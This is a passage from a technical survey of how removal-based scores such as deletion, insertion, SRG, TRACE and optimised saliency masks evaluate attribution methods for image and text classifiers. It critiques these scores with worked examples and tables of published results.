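*Making Sense of Dependence* had already noted that insertion starts far from the original image, but the measurement also shows how much of the score comes from there. The link from distance to stability is still a conjecture, because the paper has no experiment that changes only the distance. The stability may also be limited. The insertion ranking did shift with the rule on the ViT, and Blücher and colleagues got more rankings from the bottom-up order than from the top-down one, although their set-ups also varied the network and the patch size.

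Even a stable ranking would be weak evidence of faithfulness. If all eleven rules test how the network handles mostly blank images, we can learn little from their agreement about how it handles whole photographs.

### Removing information without leaving the training data

*Back to the Baseline* proposes judging a removal rule by whether it removes the information in a region and whether the altered image stays close to the training data.

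The paper measures the first property by the size of the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Smaller logits mean that the network detects less evidence for any class. The paper measures the second property by the distance between the altered image and its nearest neighbour among the training examples, using the features computed by the network under study. An image therefore counts as unusual only if its features in that network are far from those of every training example.

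Among the existing replacement rules, those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data, and no rule did well on both. Many replacements that look empty to people still influence the classifier's predictions. ResNet-50 should have given every class about the same score for an image made only of the replacement, but for most of the rules it confidently predicted some class.

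A generative model can fill a gap realistically, but it may put back the feature that was removed. The paper gives the well-known case of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, the test removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. BERT similarly restored "hot" in front of "air balloons". In another of the paper's examples, the generative model reconstructed nearly the same picture for a random selection of pixels and a structured one, so the two selections got identical deletion scores.

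The paper therefore asks for a replacement that doesn't depend on the image but does depend on the network. It constructs one by optimisation. Let $f_\ell$ be the network up to the layer before the last, $r$ a set of frequency magnitudes fixed at the dataset's average, and $\varphi$ the phases, which determine where the edges and shapes fall. The replacement image comes from the phases that make the network's features as small as possible:

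$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts frequencies back into pixels. Holding the frequency magnitudes fixed keeps the image statistically similar to a photograph. If the features reach zero, the last layer outputs only its bias terms.

According to the paper's charts, this image suppresses the logits more than the existing rules do, relative to how far it moves the input. But each network needs its own image, and those made for nine ImageNet models looked very different from one another. The paper acknowledges that the optimisation may stop at a poor solution. An image that is neutral as a whole might also stop being neutral when patches of it are placed in a photograph, because the patches create new edges.

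The larger gap is that the paper supports the new image only with the trade-off and doesn't independently check whether the resulting rankings are more correct. In the linear model, a fixed replacement image is one more reference $r$, so the best order is again the order of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The paper suggests that perturbation-based attribution methods could also benefit from its findings. But in a linear model, an occlusion method that used the same image would return exactly that order and win the test by construction.

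### Averaging out the severity of the rule

Blücher and colleagues keep the existing replacement rules and change the score. They first remove patches in random order, and the area under the resulting curve shows how severe a rule is for a given network. When diffusion filled the gaps, the network still recognised much of what remained and the area was large. The area was small when the gaps were filled with pixels from another photograph, because the network received contradictory evidence. The choice of replacement changed this area more than any other design choice, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the patch shape.

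The severity of a replacement rule also depends on the network's training. The two versions of ResNet-50 had the same architecture, but one was trained on heavily altered images. That version confidently recognised objects behind many flat patches, while the standard version did not. A grey square is therefore a mild change for one network and a severe one for the other, and a person could not tell this by looking at the picture.

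The severity of the replacement rule limits how well a score can separate good methods from bad. Let $R$ be the area under the random curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. A deletion curve can be at most $R$ better than random, since the output cannot fall below zero, and an insertion curve can be at most $1 - R$ better. A severe rule makes $R$ small and leaves little room for deletion to separate methods, while a mild rule leaves little room for insertion. Consistent with this, the measured spread between the methods' curves correlated with $R$ at 0.88 for removal from the top and −0.92 for removal from the bottom.

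The proposed remedy adds the two improvements over random, and $R$ cancels:

$$\text{SRG} = (R - A_{\text{del}}) + (A_{\text{ins}} - R) = A_{\text{ins}} - A_{\text{del}}$$

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is $A_{\text{ins}} - A_{\text{del}}$, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve for one removal rule. With the averaged scores defined earlier, it equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. In the three-word model, the order A, B, C gets 0.325 − 0.225 = 0.1, the order A, C, B gets 0, and C, A, B gets −0.1, while a random order gets 0 on average. Where the two scores conflict, SRG therefore favours the Shapley ranking, but only because it weights them equally.

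SRG produced 7 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and the rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. SRG's value also varied less than the one-sided scores. For LRP, its variance across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided scores.

*Back to the Baseline* repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 removal rules, and found that SRG was as unstable as deletion and insertion. It attributes the different result to the earlier rules, arguing that none of them removed much information. This may not be the whole reason, because the second test also ranked twice as many methods and the earlier set-ups did include one severe rule.

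The linear example shows why SRG could not have worked in general. Under zero replacement, the order 1, 2 has an average insertion height of 11/3 and an average deletion height of 10/3, so it scores 1/3 and the reverse order scores −1/3. If the rule instead lowers each feature by 1, the order 1, 2 scores −2/3 and the reverse order scores 2/3. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the rule's severity, but the rule still determines which features have the largest effect.

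Using the same replacement as the test also remains an advantage. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four replacements and scored each version under all four. The matching version had the highest SRG in three of the tests and was 0.0015 below the highest in the fourth. The worst mismatched version scored between 0.036 and 0.072 lower than the matching one, depending on the test. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, matching Shapley values scored 0.47, the worst mismatched version 0.40 and LRP 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values won even with the wrong replacement. But matching accounts for 0.07 of the 0.12 lead over LRP, and some of the remaining 0.05 may reflect a more general resemblance, since Shapley values and SRG both measure the effect of removing patches.

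### Changing each pixel by one brightness level

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid replacement altogether. They change each pixel value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that makes the network's prediction worse. This is an adversarial attack, a small change to an input designed to cause an error. The particular attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes its directions from the gradient of the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises:

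$$\delta_i = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The test starts from the fully altered image and restores the original pixels in the order given by the heatmap. A good heatmap should bring the output back quickly, so a large area under the output curve is good.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods and two controls on 15 combinations of a dataset and a convolutional network. The controls were random noise and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Random noise should rank last and the edge detector second to last.

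| Score | Noise came last (of 15) | Edges came second to last (of 15) | Mean rank correlation between combinations | Share of steps in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 | 0.648 |
| Insertion from black | 11 | 4 | 0.353 | 0.671 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 | 12 | 0.432 | 0.654 |
| One-level perturbation | 15 | 15 | 0.466 | 0.967 |

The controls are the strongest part of this evidence, because an acceptable test should at least rank noise last. Deletion ranked it last in only 2 of the 15 combinations and on average scored it slightly better than Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The lead in consistency over insertion from blur is small (0.466 against 0.432, with standard deviations of 0.252 and 0.314). Changes this small produce a smooth curve almost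 automatically, so the smoothness doesn't show that the ranking is right.

SmoothGrad came first on average with 0.562 and the plain gradient second with 0.544, while the next method reached only 0.496. Under insertion from blur, the plain gradient had come last of the 14 real methods. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available. But their test builds its perturbation from the gradient. For a small $\epsilon$, restoring pixel $i$ reduces the loss by approximately

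$$\epsilon \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right| ,$$

so the best order is roughly the order of the absolute gradients, which a gradient heatmap supplies directly. In the linear model the match is exact, because the attack lowers the output by $\epsilon |w_i|$ for each feature. For the two features with weights 1 and 3 this is the rule that lowers both by the same amount and puts feature 2 first. The new test therefore favours gradient methods much as deletion with zeros favours occlusion with zeros.

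Repeating the experiments with a stronger attack left the ranking unchanged, but that attack also follows the gradient. The claim that the altered images remain ordinary inputs is also doubtful. Their distribution of pixel values barely changes, yet the attack changed the network's decision for 95.8 percent of the chest X-rays, which few ordinary changes of brightness would do.

### Black, white and missing patches in breast MRI

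In a transformer, unlike in a convolutional network, a developer can exclude a patch from the attention computation, so nothing has to replace it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this attention masking with three replacement values on breast MRI scans. The classifier sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and was right on 57 percent of the 116 test samples.

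The black and white replacements were far outside the test scans' intensity range. The third replacement was each scan's minimum intensity. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
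|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.342 | 0.327 | **0.336** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.332** | **0.323** | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Lead of the best method over random | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but the order changes only slightly in these numbers. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap first place by margins of 0.010 or less, well within their overlapping confidence intervals, and the other two methods in the table keep their positions throughout. GMAR, another method, is harder to rank because the paper reports its area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

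The gap between the methods and random removal changed far more. Under black replacement, no method was clearly better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was nominally worse, so someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that all the heatmaps were useless. With attention masking, the two best methods were far ahead of random. The lead grows with the random area from left to right in the table, as Blücher and colleagues' argument about severity predicts for deletion. Black patches damage the prediction wherever they fall, so it matters little which patches a heatmap selects.

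Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking as the most principled form of removal. Blücher and colleagues independently found that omitting patches inside a ViT affected its output about as much as filling them by diffusion, which suggests that omission is also a mild intervention. The MRI comparison does not test whether evaluation by attention masking would favour a method that itself masks attention, because none of the compared methods computes its heatmap by removing patches.

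## Searching directly for the explanation with the best score

If methods do better when they resemble the score, a method that computes the score and searches for the explanation that maximises it should do best. Zhou and Shah built such a method for text. Earlier researchers had argued against the scores because methods resembled them, but Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should settle for less than the maximum if a score measures the quality of an explanation.

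### Solving a metric

Let $m(x, e)$ be the value that a metric gives to explanation $e$ of input $x$, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. An explanation $e^*$ solves the metric for that input if

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathbb{R}^L .$$

Occlusion already gets the best possible score on two published metrics. One is the deletion rank correlation, which compares a method's attributions with the drops in the model's output when single words are removed. Occlusion always scores 1 because it defines its attributions as those same drops.

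The other metric checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. With two classes, the prediction flips when the probability of the predicted class drops below one half. Occlusion gives the top rank to the word whose deletion lowers that probability the most. If deleting that word doesn't flip the prediction, deleting any other single word won't either, so no explanation can score better on this metric.

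Zhou and Shah state this second result for any number of classes, but it can fail with three. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Deleting one word changes them to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and deleting another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. Occlusion ranks the first word higher because deleting it lowers the predicted class's probability more, but only deleting the second word changes the prediction.

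One could object that these two metrics are poor. If a review calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", deleting one adjective is unlikely to flip the prediction, so the flip metric can't separate good rankings from bad ones. Zhou and Shah therefore turn to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they consider the most widely used metrics. They optimize the difference, $\Delta$ = comprehensiveness − sufficiency, which Blücher and colleagues later proposed for images as the symmetric relevance gain.

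### Why a search is feasible

There are infinitely many attribution vectors, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how a vector ranks the features. An input with $L$ words has $L!$ possible rankings. For 19 words, the average length in the experiment below, this is about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$, still far too many to try.

The second useful property is that both scores are sums over steps:

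$$m(x, e) = \sum_{l=0}^{L} h\big(x, e^{(l)}\big),$$

where $e^{(l)}$ contains only the $l$ highest-ranked features. The first few words of a ranking therefore have a partial score that later choices cannot change.

Beam search uses this to build a ranking from the top. At each step it extends every partial ranking by each of the remaining words, computes the partial scores and keeps the $B$ best rankings, where $B$ is the number of beams. The table shows the search on the three-word model with comprehensiveness as the score. The number after each ranking is the total fall in output so far, and ties are broken alphabetically.

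| Step | One beam: tried | One beam: kept | Two beams: tried | Two beams: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0; B 0; C 0.1 | C | A 0; B 0; C 0.1 | C and A |
| 2 | CA 0.2; CB 0.2 | CA | CA 0.2; CB 0.2; AB 0.6; AC 0.1 | AB and CA |
| 3 | CAB 0.9 | CAB | ABC 1.3; CAB 0.9 | ABC |

Dividing by four gives a comprehensiveness of 0.225 for one beam and 0.325 for two. With one beam, the first step is the same as occlusion, so the search picks C and never tests removing A and B first. With two beams, the search also keeps A as a candidate, and the value of removing A becomes clear at the second step.

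With $\Delta$ as the target, a single beam finds the best order for this model. Removing A alone leaves the output unchanged, and keeping A alone lowers it by only 0.1, so A contributes 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 to the sum. C contributes 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The search therefore takes A first, then B. A single beam may also do well on real sentences partly because $\Delta$ measures the effect of both removing each word and keeping it alone.

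An exact search is also possible. Each term depends on which words are in the top $l$, not on their order, so one could compare sets of words instead of orderings. For 19 words there are about 524,000 sets, which is still a lot of model evaluations for one sentence.

The search returns only ranks, not magnitudes. Zhou and Shah shift the ranks up or down so that their signs match those from occlusion as closely as possible, since occlusion marks words that count against the prediction. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a score that also uses the sizes of the attributions. Searching over orders alone would not work for such a score, but Zhou and Shah note that gradient descent could optimise a score that varies smoothly with the attributions.

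### The search against LIME on film reviews

The experiment used a public RoBERTa classifier for SST-2 and test sentences from SST, leaving out those that people had rated near neutral. The search used 100 beams and optimized $\Delta$.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | **0.740** | **0.020** | **0.720** |
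| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search scored best on both parts of the difference, which suggests to Zhou and Shah that one explanation can be optimal for both. The three-word model shows that this isn't always possible, but the two parts may conflict only slightly in most film reviews. LIME and SHAP, which remove many subsets of words, scored closest to the search.

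The search was also fast. With one beam, it reached a score of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649. With 100 beams, it took 4.37 seconds, and most of the improvement came from the first ten beams.

### Does the search over-fit?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The search might exploit the formula for $\Delta$ and do badly on closely related scores, so Zhou and Shah also tested it on four others. Two are the scores that occlusion solves. The third is the fraction of words one must remove, in ranked order, before the prediction flips. The fourth is the insertion rank correlation, which is high if the output rises steadily as words are put back from least to most important.

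| Method | Top word flips the prediction (higher is better) | Fraction removed before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation | Insertion rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **26.4%** | 40.6% | **1.000** | 0.396 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Search | 25.0% | **25.2%** | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
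| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | **0.599** |

Random rankings do best in the last column because the score is flawed. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so they are added back first and the output falls before it rises. With a random ranking, the output rises more steadily.

On the other three scores, the search did about as well as the best existing methods. This is fairly weak evidence against over-fitting, because all of these scores delete words from the same sentences and query the same model. The comparison also uses only one removal rule, although changing the rule changed which method won in Ju and colleagues' experiments.

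The search might also overfit to the classifier. A word could rank high only because deleting it from one particular partial sentence happens to change the output a lot. LIME and SHAP are protected from this because they average over many partial sentences. To test for overfitting, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, which changes the context in which each word is removed. If the search relied on particular contexts, its scores should get much worse. They worsened slightly faster than those of other methods on comprehensiveness and on the fraction of words removed before the prediction flips, but the search was still ahead at a noise level of 4 ranks, where two neighbouring words swap places about 43 percent of the time.

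The noise test can only detect words whose effect depends on a precise context. It would miss a word whose deletion makes almost any sentence unnatural, because that word would keep its influence. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deletion can create off-distribution inputs but leave the problem to others. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) address this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on sentences with a random share of the words masked, then running the same beam search on the fine-tuned model.

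The attributions from the search also matched human ratings of how positive each word is more closely than those of any other method except LIME. This comparison is informative only if the classifier relies on words that people find positive or negative.

### Recovering words that the model had to use

The most independent test used planted evidence. Zhou and Shah gave the sentences random labels, so the original text could not predict them, and then changed the text to match the label. A model trained on this data has to rely on the changes. The researchers inserted a single word such as "excellent" or a sentence such as "This is a great movie!" at the beginning or end, or replaced common words, for example turning every article into "the" for one label and "a" for the other. The two-sided versions used different changes for each label, while the one-sided versions changed only positive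 examples.

Precision is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, counting as many top words as there are planted ones:

| Method | Word, two-sided | Word, one-sided | Sentence, two-sided | Sentence, one-sided | Replacement, two-sided | Replacement, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.67 | **0.92** | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.72** | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
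| SHAP | 0.98 | **1.00** | 0.61 | 0.75 | **0.65** | **0.62** |
| Occlusion | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.72** | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search succeeded most clearly on one-sided sentences, where deletion matches what the model learned. Deleting the planted sentence turns a positive example into an ordinary negative one, so the output changes sharply and the search finds the right words. In the two-sided version, deleting the positive sentence leaves a text with no planted sentence, which belongs to neither class. In the replacement versions, the model distinguishes "the" from "a", and deleting "the" doesn't produce "a".

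A second measure is how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted words. For one-sided sentences, the search needed 38 percent of the ranking, compared with 32 percent for LIME and 30 percent for the plain gradient. The gradient was also best for two-sided sentences, although it had the lowest $\Delta$ of all the real methods. A high removal score therefore did not reliably indicate which method would find the evidence.

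### The same search on images

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, searched for the best order of removal in images so that they could study the deletion metric without depending on existing attribution methods. Researchers often justify a new version of the metric by showing that it ranks a few familiar methods consistently. Wang and Wang call this circular, because the metric is supposed to judge those methods. The conclusion can also depend on which methods are chosen, since replacing the removed parts of an image with blur instead of zeros changed the deletion curves of integrated gradients a lot and those of Grad-CAM much less.

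Their framework, TRACE (short for trajectory importance), divides an image into a grid, usually of 49 patches. These have about $6 \times 10^{62}$ possible orders. The main version uses simulated annealing, a search method that works on complete orders:

1. Start from a random order and compute its score, the insertion area minus the deletion area.
2. Swap two randomly chosen patches and compute the change in score, $\delta$.
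3. Keep the swap if the score improved. Otherwise keep it with probability $e^{\delta/T}$, which lets the search leave a poor region.
4. Lower the "temperature" $T$ by 0.1 percent, so that bad swaps become rarer, and repeat, up to 5,000 times.

A greedy version takes less compute and ranks one patch at a time, like a beam search with one beam. It is optimal for a linear model, where the effect of a patch doesn't depend on the others. A beam search with several beams can avoid some of the greedy version's mistakes, since two beams were enough to keep A from being discarded in the three-word model. Wang and Wang are therefore too harsh on multi-beam search when they dismiss Zhou and Shah's beam search as a relaxed greedy scheme with the same drawbacks. Simulated annealing did best in their comparison of search algorithms, but the comparison didn't include beam search.

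The abstract claims a guarantee of almost optimal results, but the paper supports this with a bound and an experiment. The bound comes from finding, for each number $k$, the $k$ patches whose joint removal lowers the output most. No removal order can score higher than the average of these largest drops, and it may be that no order reaches it, because the best set of one size need not contain the best smaller set. In the three-word model, the best single removal is C and the best pair is A and B, so the bound on comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.35, while the best order reaches 0.325. On images divided into 16 patches, TRACE's curve was almost indistinguishable from the bound. Computing the bound for 49 patches would take far too long, so the claim that TRACE is nearly optimal there is an extrapolation.

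The paper also claims that finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Its proof doesn't work, because it lets the network's output depend on the order in which patches were removed, while a network only receives the patches that remain. The claim is still correct, because a network could output 0 when the remaining patches encode a solution to a logical formula and 1 otherwise. The best order would then reveal whether a solution exists.

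On ImageNet with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the searches scored far above the existing methods. The scores are summed over the removal steps, and higher is better:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11.52 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.005 |
| TRACE, greedy | 27.09 | 0.7 |
| TRACE, 100 swaps | 28.42 | 4.1 |
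| TRACE, 5,000 swaps | **31.69** | 200.6 |

The search nearly doubled the best existing score here, while on film reviews it beat LIME by 11 percent. Either the heatmaps miss much of what the network uses, or the search finds combinations of patches whose influence on the network matters little when the photograph is whole. A picture of a sea snake fits both explanations. TRACE removed a small bump on the ground almost last. Wang and Wang suggest that the network mistakes the bump for part of a snake, which would be a real discovery about the network. But the bump may look like a snake only once most of the picture is gone.

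### What TRACE recommends for benchmarks

Wang and Wang advise removing patches rather than single pixels. When they removed the same area from random parts of an image, the output fell faster with small patches than with large ones, which indicates that the unnatural image, rather than the missing content, caused the difference.

They also conclude that the replacement value hardly matters for patches. They cite the similar best scores for zeros, means and blurring (between 31.69 and 33.84 on ResNet-18), but different orders can have similar best scores. Their table of existing methods is better evidence, because all eight methods kept the same ranks on ResNet-18 under all three replacements. On AlexNet, however, RISE moved from fifth place to first, and *Back to the Baseline* found unstable rankings for the same combined score with a wider range of replacements.

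Their third recommendation is to remove the least important patches first, which is equivalent to insertion, or to use the difference between insertion and deletion. Removing the most important patches first gives a good score to any small change that breaks the prediction, including changes that do so only by making the image unnatural. But *Back to the Baseline* found that insertion scores come mostly from images far from the training data, so insertion has a similar problem at other steps.

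Researchers should specify whether a benchmark measures probabilities or logits. On ResNet-18, the order that TRACE optimised for logits scored only 24.98 when the test used probabilities.

### The best score as a yardstick

A search shows how high a score can go, which is useful even to someone who doesn't want its explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses Zhou and Shah's beam search for this purpose. On one dataset, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a value of 0.25 is excellent for the first and poor for the second.

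Even a perfect explanation can score differently on different models. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four features, one with contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Ranking the features correctly gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, only because the second concentrates its output on fewer features. They propose to rescale each score between the lowest and highest possible values for that model and input:

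$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the three-word model, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.2 to 0.325, so SHAP's rescaled score is 1 and occlusion's is 0.2. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare unscaled scores across models, and report that rescaling can change which model appears to have the more faithful explanations. The rescaled score still measures only the effect of removal, and the search can still maximise it.

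### A definition or a test

To explain why searching works, Zhou and Shah compare explanations with predictions. Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires the correct labels, which the classifier doesn't have. A removal score requires only the input, the explanation and the model, and the explanation method has access to all of these. It can therefore compute its own score and improve it before the evaluation. Planting evidence restores the hidden information, because the method has no access to the experimenter's record of which words were planted, but this test is limited to the kinds of evidence that experimenters can plant.

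The same reasoning leads to what Zhou and Shah call the duality of definition and evaluation. Every metric defines an explanation method, namely the search for its maximum. In the other direction, every method $d$ defines a metric that penalises the distance from its own output:

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$$

The method $d$ always gets the best score on this metric. Nobody would accept that as evidence for $d$, and Zhou and Shah describe the logic as seemingly circular. Yet in practice researchers use gradients almost only as a definition and comprehensiveness almost only as a test, while they use occlusion as both. Zhou and Shah would prefer to study these concepts independently of their role, for example by asking how similar two of them are, but no formal theory for this exists.

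They conclude that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the measure of quality, there is no reason to use anything but the search. They recommend it to practitioners and have released it as a software package. Other papers also optimise the evaluation scores directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution network on deletion and insertion. *PhaseWin* (2026) reports that greedy search is still the strongest optimiser of these scores for images, and reaches 92.5 percent of greedy search's insertion area with an average of 955 model evaluations instead of 1,745.

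A sceptic can accept all of these scores and still draw the opposite conclusion, because once a method maximises a score, that score defines the explanation, and a high value shows only that the optimiser worked. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to TRACE, arguing that it finds removal sequences that change the prediction as much as possible, whereas an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2024) also expresses doubt that current scores can guide research. Wang and Wang recommend TRACE as an explanation method, but they end their paper by asking whether the explanation that maximises a metric is the one people want.

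The planted-evidence results slightly favour the sceptic. If a higher $\Delta$ meant a better account of the model, the search should have beaten LIME and SHAP on these tests too. On precision, it led in one of the six set-ups, tied for first in two and trailed in three. Its explanations seem roughly as good as those of LIME and SHAP, so optimising the score did no obvious harm but brought no consistent improvement.

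Zhou and Shah propose to evaluate explanations by "demonstrable utility" instead. People who have the explanation should do measurably better than people who don't at some practical task, such as finding spurious correlations during development or auditing a model for fairness. An explanation method cannot compute this result in advance from the model alone. Zhou and Shah concede that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with such tasks at all. Usefulness also differs from faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a system with meaningless highlights showed.

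## Masks trained on the score that judges them

Beam search and TRACE run a new search on every input to find the best order in which to remove features. Image researchers had begun to optimise explanations earlier, using masks instead of orders. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Because these values are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them until the masked image produces the desired output. By 2026, researchers were training neural networks to produce attributions with good insertion and deletion scores.

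### The deletion game

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal stops a network from recognising the object. They call this the deletion game. The solution is the mask that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\big].$$

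The last term is the class score. $\Phi$ applies the removal rule, usually blur, wherever the mask is low, and $f_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$. The score is averaged over $\tau$, a random shift of the image by a few pixels, so the mask can't depend on exact alignment.

The first term is the size of the removed region, summed over all pixels $u$. Without it, the best mask could blur the whole picture. The middle term adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which penalises ragged masks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much size and smoothness matter relative to the class score.

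Fong and Vedaldi also describe a preservation game, in which the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the class score high. The two games correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, except that they penalize mask size instead of fixing the number of features.

### How a mask becomes an adversarial pattern

A mask for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 values. If the mask dims the pixels by an average of 1 percent, the size term is the same as if it deleted a square of about 22 by 22 pixels. Gradient descent can distribute this dimming in any pattern of tiny changes, and it finds the one that lowers the class score most. Attackers construct adversarial examples in much the same way.

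*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows such a mask for a cat. The change to the picture is almost invisible, but the classifier no longer recognises a tabby. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask adds sharp artefacts to the sky and leaves the pole it was supposed to delete. These masks show that the network is vulnerable to such patterns, but not which parts of the unaltered photograph it relies on.

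The remedies restrict which masks are possible. Besides using the smoothness term and the random shifts, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, then enlarge and blur it. They also prefer to replace removed regions with a blurred version of the image, because constant colours or noise make it easier to create sharp contrasts.

Fong and Vedaldi optimised one mask jointly under three removal rules (constant colour, noise and blur), with penalties ten times weaker than their usual ones. The mask still contained artefacts, in the form of structured swirls along the rim of a cup.

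Their evaluation partly repeats their objective. They argue that their masks suppress the class score better than other heatmaps do, which is what the masks were optimised to do. In another test, they drew boxes around the highlighted regions and again used blur to remove the contents. Their method needed the smallest boxes to suppress the score.

In one experiment, Fong and Vedaldi tested masks trained with blur on removal rules not used in training. They simplified the masks into black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs using blur, constant colour and noise. GoogLeNet's class score fell quickly under all three rules, which suggests that the masks' effect didn't depend only on the network's sensitivity to blur. The test included no competing method, so it doesn't show whether the masks would still outperform others under a rule they weren't trained with.

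### A network that predicts masks

Optimising a mask takes hundreds of steps per image. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict the mask in a single pass, at more than 100 images per second. This network receives a picture and a class, and its training minimises

$$\lambda_1 R \;+\; \lambda_2 \bar{m} \;-\; \log p_{\text{kept}} \;+\; \lambda_3\, p_{\text{rest}}^{\,\lambda_4}.$$

$R$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value. $p_{\text{kept}}$ is the classifier's probability for the class when only the highlighted region is kept, and the third term rewards a high value. $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability when that region is removed, and the fourth term penalises a high value, so the objective combines both games.

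Dabkowski and Gal argue that the mask network discourages adversarial patterns because it must learn one way of making masks that works for 250,000 training images. They concede that the network could still learn such patterns in theory. To keep it from adapting to a single removal rule, they filled the removed regions with blur half the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise. A network that receives the class could also encode it in the mask's shape, which a later section discusses.

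The same paper introduced a metric. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, enlarges it to full size and shows it to the classifier. If the rectangle covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability $p$, the score is

$$s(a,p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p),$$

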